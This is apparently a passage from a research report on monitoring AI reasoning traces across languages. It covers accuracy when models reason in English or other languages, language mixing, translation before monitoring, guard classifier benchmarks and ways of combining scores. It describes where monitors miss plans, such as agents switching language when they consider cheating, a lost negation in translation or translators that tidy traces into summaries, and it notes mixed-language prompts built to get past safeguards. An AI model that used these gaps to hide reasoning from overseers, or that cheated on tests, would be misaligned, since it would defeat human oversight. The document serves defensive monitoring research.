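Models may favour English because they get more answers right in it. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models maths problems in nine non-English languages and had them reason either in English or in the problem's language. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on 20,000 English traces.

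| Language of the problem | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94% | 89% |
| Japanese | 93% | 78% |
| Thai | 92% | 77% |
| Chinese | 96% | 71% |
| Telugu | 90% | 30% |
| Swahili | 71% | 21% |

The model evidently understood most of the Telugu problems but couldn't reason through them in Telugu. Training it only on English traces probably widened the gap. The ranking of the languages also depends on the model. After the same training, Gemma 3 12B did better when reasoning in Swahili (40%) than in Japanese (33%).

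Pushing a model to reason in the requested language hurts accuracy more on problems that need long reasoning. When Qi and colleagues did this with the 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0% on competition problems but rose slightly on school problems, from 70.2% to 71.7%. The loss may also be smaller for stronger models. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the user's language, and that the choice mattered least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If later models lose little accuracy by reasoning in Thai, they may switch to English less often, and monitors could encounter more Thai traces.

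Developers can also train a model to reason in a chosen language, so that users can check its reasoning. The training in *MET* raised Qwen3-4B's use of the user's language to about 90%. Jinnai got 100% Japanese traces from a version of Qwen3-8B with extra Japanese pretraining. That model stayed competitive on most English benchmarks but trailed on Japanese maths and science questions. Without the extra pretraining, rewarding Japanese had almost no effect, and only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps.

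Jinnai's model also learned to open about 85% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. A monitor that treats doubts about permission as a warning sign could therefore flag many harmless maths traces.

The language a model reasons in can affect how much reasoning there is to read. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, checked its work, backtracked and set sub-goals more often when it reasoned in English than in the language of the question. The extra steps could give a monitor more evidence, but the researchers counted them only on school maths problems and didn't test monitors.

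### Traces that mix languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in answers to 500 maths problems, ignoring formulas. QwQ-32B-Preview switched language in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. Its answers to Chinese prompts averaged seven switches, but only about 4% of their tokens were in English. The later QwQ-32B switched in 29% of its answers to Chinese prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 in 27%.

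Many of the switches were single technical terms, which a bilingual monitor should handle easily. But sometimes the model switched entirely to English when it got stuck. If an agent does the same when an honest solution fails, its reasoning about cheating may be in a different language from the one it started in. A system that identifies the language from the first few lines would then apply the wrong threshold to that reasoning.

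The researchers trace most of the mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer without constraining the language of the reasoning. Before such training, the base model mixed languages in 15% of its answers to Chinese prompts, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 9%. In another model, mixing increased during reinforcement learning because mixed answers earned higher rewards. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation less well, because R1, which DeepSeek rewarded for staying in one language, mixed more often (27%) than R1-Zero, which had no such reward (11%).

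The balance of languages in the training data probably matters too. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found the most mixing when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing also increased with difficulty and was more common in science and maths than in other subjects. They measured it with entropy:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here, pₗ is the average share of lines in language l across all traces. If half the traces are entirely in English and half entirely in French, H is the same as if every trace were half English and half French. H can therefore be high even when no individual trace mixes languages.

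Wang and colleagues also controlled which script the models used by blocking tokens from all other scripts. On logic puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, models did worst when restricted to the native script. Restricting them to Latin letters raised accuracy in Hindi by 44% to 115%. But a model that can't write Devanagari will probably reason in English instead of Hindi, so the gain may come from switching languages rather than scripts. The French results also suggest this, because French already uses Latin letters, yet French prompts produced the highest entropy of the six languages tested in three of the four DeepSeek-R1 models.

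Preventing a model from mixing languages can reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on 500 maths problems in Chinese fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some of that loss could come from interrupting phrases the model would normally write, such as a standard English line before the final answer. The same restriction improved accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

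Lin and Jurgens had a language model rate mixed traces. Those from Burmese prompts scored high for fluency but lower for using words with the right meaning, so a monitor could read such a trace easily and still misunderstand the plan.

Researchers don't seem to have tested monitors on traces that mix languages. The closest evidence comes from tests of guard classifiers on mixed-language prompts. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) included such prompts, designed to get past a model's safeguards, and in BabelSafe's later test PolyGuard handled mixed prompts much better than Qwen3Guard did. To test monitors directly, researchers could take English traces in which one sentence reveals the harmful plan and make two copies of each. They would translate only that sentence into Hindi in one copy, and everything else in the other. If the monitor missed the plan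 only in the first copy, the language of the key sentence would matter more than how much of the trace is in Hindi.

### What translation could gain and lose

Translation into English gives the monitor text in the language it probably reads best, with a normal number of tokens. The Nepali trace in the earlier example, which was too long for the monitor's context window, would fit easily in English, and the translator could translate the original in parts.

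Translation can reduce how much the monitor reads, but that doesn't make the whole system cheaper. Suppose a trace takes 120,000 tokens in the original language and 40,000 in English. Without translation, the monitor reads 120,000 tokens and writes a short verdict. With translation, the translator reads 120,000 tokens and writes 40,000, which the monitor then reads. Writing tokens usually costs more than reading them. Translation also adds a delay, which could be a problem if the monitor has to stop an action before it happens.

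A translator can also make the same errors as a monitor reading the original. If it overlooks a Turkish negative suffix, the monitor receives the opposite of the plan. If it adds "I" to a Chinese sentence with no subject, the monitor can't tell that the original didn't specify who deleted the test.

Traces are also hard to translate because they are long and untidy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, reports that asking a translator to render a chain of thought "returns a tidy summary". Such a summary might omit that an agent considered cheating. Translating one sentence at a time would make omissions easier to detect. Translation can still preserve useful reasoning. Barua and colleagues found that models learned more from English traces translated into the target language than from traces another model wrote in that language.

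Translation is also least reliable in many of the languages where monitors most need it. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages through four other languages and back. Another model compared the result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The table shows the share of passages that reached the pass mark of 80 out of 100.

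| Translator | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 95% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 90% | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 43% | 1% |

The low-resource chains included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. A monitoring system needs only one translation, into English, while this test required five. If each step were equally reliable and errors were independent, Gemini's 59% would mean about 90% per step. But the pass mark is lenient for monitoring, because a passage with four major errors still passes and one lost negation can be enough to hide a plan. Translators also did much worse on informal text than on the test's other categories, which is a concern because traces are often conversational.

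### Tests of translated and original text

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared classifying toxic text in its original language with classifying it after translation into English. The table gives the AUC of the best system of each kind, with languages ordered from most web text to least. Some classifiers were trained on the same dataset used for testing, so they have a separate column.

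| Language | Original text, trained on the same dataset | Original text, trained on other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
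| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translation did better than classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, but in four of those 13, both methods did worse than guessing. At least one method beat chance in ten languages, and translation did better in nine of them. The researchers picked the best system after testing, which favoured translation because there were more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages when both methods used the same classifier.

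The study also concludes that translation helps more in languages with more text, which would make it least useful where monitors perform worst. That trend may come largely from one dataset of abusive comments. The dataset supplied Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada, five of the seven languages with the least text, and every method failed on it. Amharic, with the least text of all, had the highest AUC after translation. That score is surprising because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model.

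*No One Fits All* (2026) found the opposite trend on exam questions, where translation helped most in low-resource languages and the advantage shrank as translations improved. The tasks differ in what a translation must preserve. A chemistry question may still be answerable in a rough translation, while a slur can lose its force entirely. A plain statement in a trace, such as "I will delete the test", would probably survive rough translation too, but a veiled hint could be lost as easily as a slur's force.

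The Meta study's LLM judge is closer to an LLM monitor. Llama 3.1 8B translated the comments and judged them, and it was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of seven low-resource languages. So translation can help even when the same model does both jobs, although the faulty dataset may affect this result too. The result fits what Zhao and colleagues found with translated Swahili and Telugu traces.

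Other results favour using the original text over a translation. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), which used language models to classify Luxembourgish news comments, found that DeepSeek did better on the original comments than on English translations, even when people had corrected the translations. It recommends keeping the original text. In the Igbo test described earlier, translating answers changed more than a quarter of a judge's harm labels.

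In the Meta study, Llama 3.1 8B also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language but improved detection mainly in well-resourced ones. A monitoring system should treat a refusal as a missing translation and send the original text to the monitor, because the refusal contains nothing an English classifier would flag.

### Choosing what the monitor reads

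For a small guard trained mainly on English, the evidence favors translation in languages that translators handle well. The case for translation is weaker if the guard has trained on suitable examples in the language. Compared with classifiers trained on the same dataset, translation did better in three languages, equally well in two and worse in two.

A frontier LLM monitor probably gains little from translating German or Chinese, and reading the original avoids the added cost and errors of translation. For low-resource languages, translation is worth testing, even if the monitor has to do the translating. If a trace mixes languages, the system can translate only the passages the monitor reads badly and keep the original beside them. For a language such as Guarani, both the monitor and the translator may be unreliable, in which case the system would have to rely more on the agent's actions.

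A developer could also have the monitor score both the original trace and its translation. Suppose that, at a 5% false positive rate, the monitor catches 26% of bad traces in the original and 50% in translation, and that its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and independent errors. Flagging a trace when either score crosses its threshold would catch 63% of bad traces but raise the false positive rate to almost 10%. At that same rate, the translation alone would catch 64%, so flagging on either score gains nothing from the original. Averaging the two scores would catch 59% while keeping the false positive rate at 5%. The real gain from averaging would probably be smaller, because a passage that misleads the monitor in one version will often mislead it in the other.
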